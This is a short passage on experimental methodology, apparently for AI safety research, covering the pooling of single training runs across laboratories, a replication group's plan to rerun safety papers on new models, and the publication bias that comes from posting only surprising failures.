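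Pooling single runs from several groups helps with the shortage of seeds, and can be better than running all the seeds in one laboratory. Suppose the average cost varies between laboratories' implementations with a standard deviation of 5, in addition to the standard deviations assumed earlier, 5 between seeds and 20 between episodes. With 20 episodes per run, ten seeds from one laboratory estimate the method's average cost across implementations with a standard error of 5.4. One seed from each of ten laboratories gives a standard error of 2.6, and a bug in one laboratory's code affects only one of the ten runs. The groups have to use the same task, cost limit, training budget and evaluation.

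In *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, the replication group Second Look Research plans to repeat existing experiments on each new language model, for up to about $5,000 per paper, and record the results in a tracker. The group intends to post results even when it finds nothing unexpected. Its tracker would pool results across models rather than seeds, but a similar one could collect single training runs.

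Such a tracker would be misleading if people posted only surprising failures. If a setup passes on 80% of seeds and 50 groups each try it once, about ten runs will fail. If only ten failures were posted, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would have a lower limit of 69%, although the true rate is 20%. Groups would have to register each run before training so that anyone could see which results were missing.
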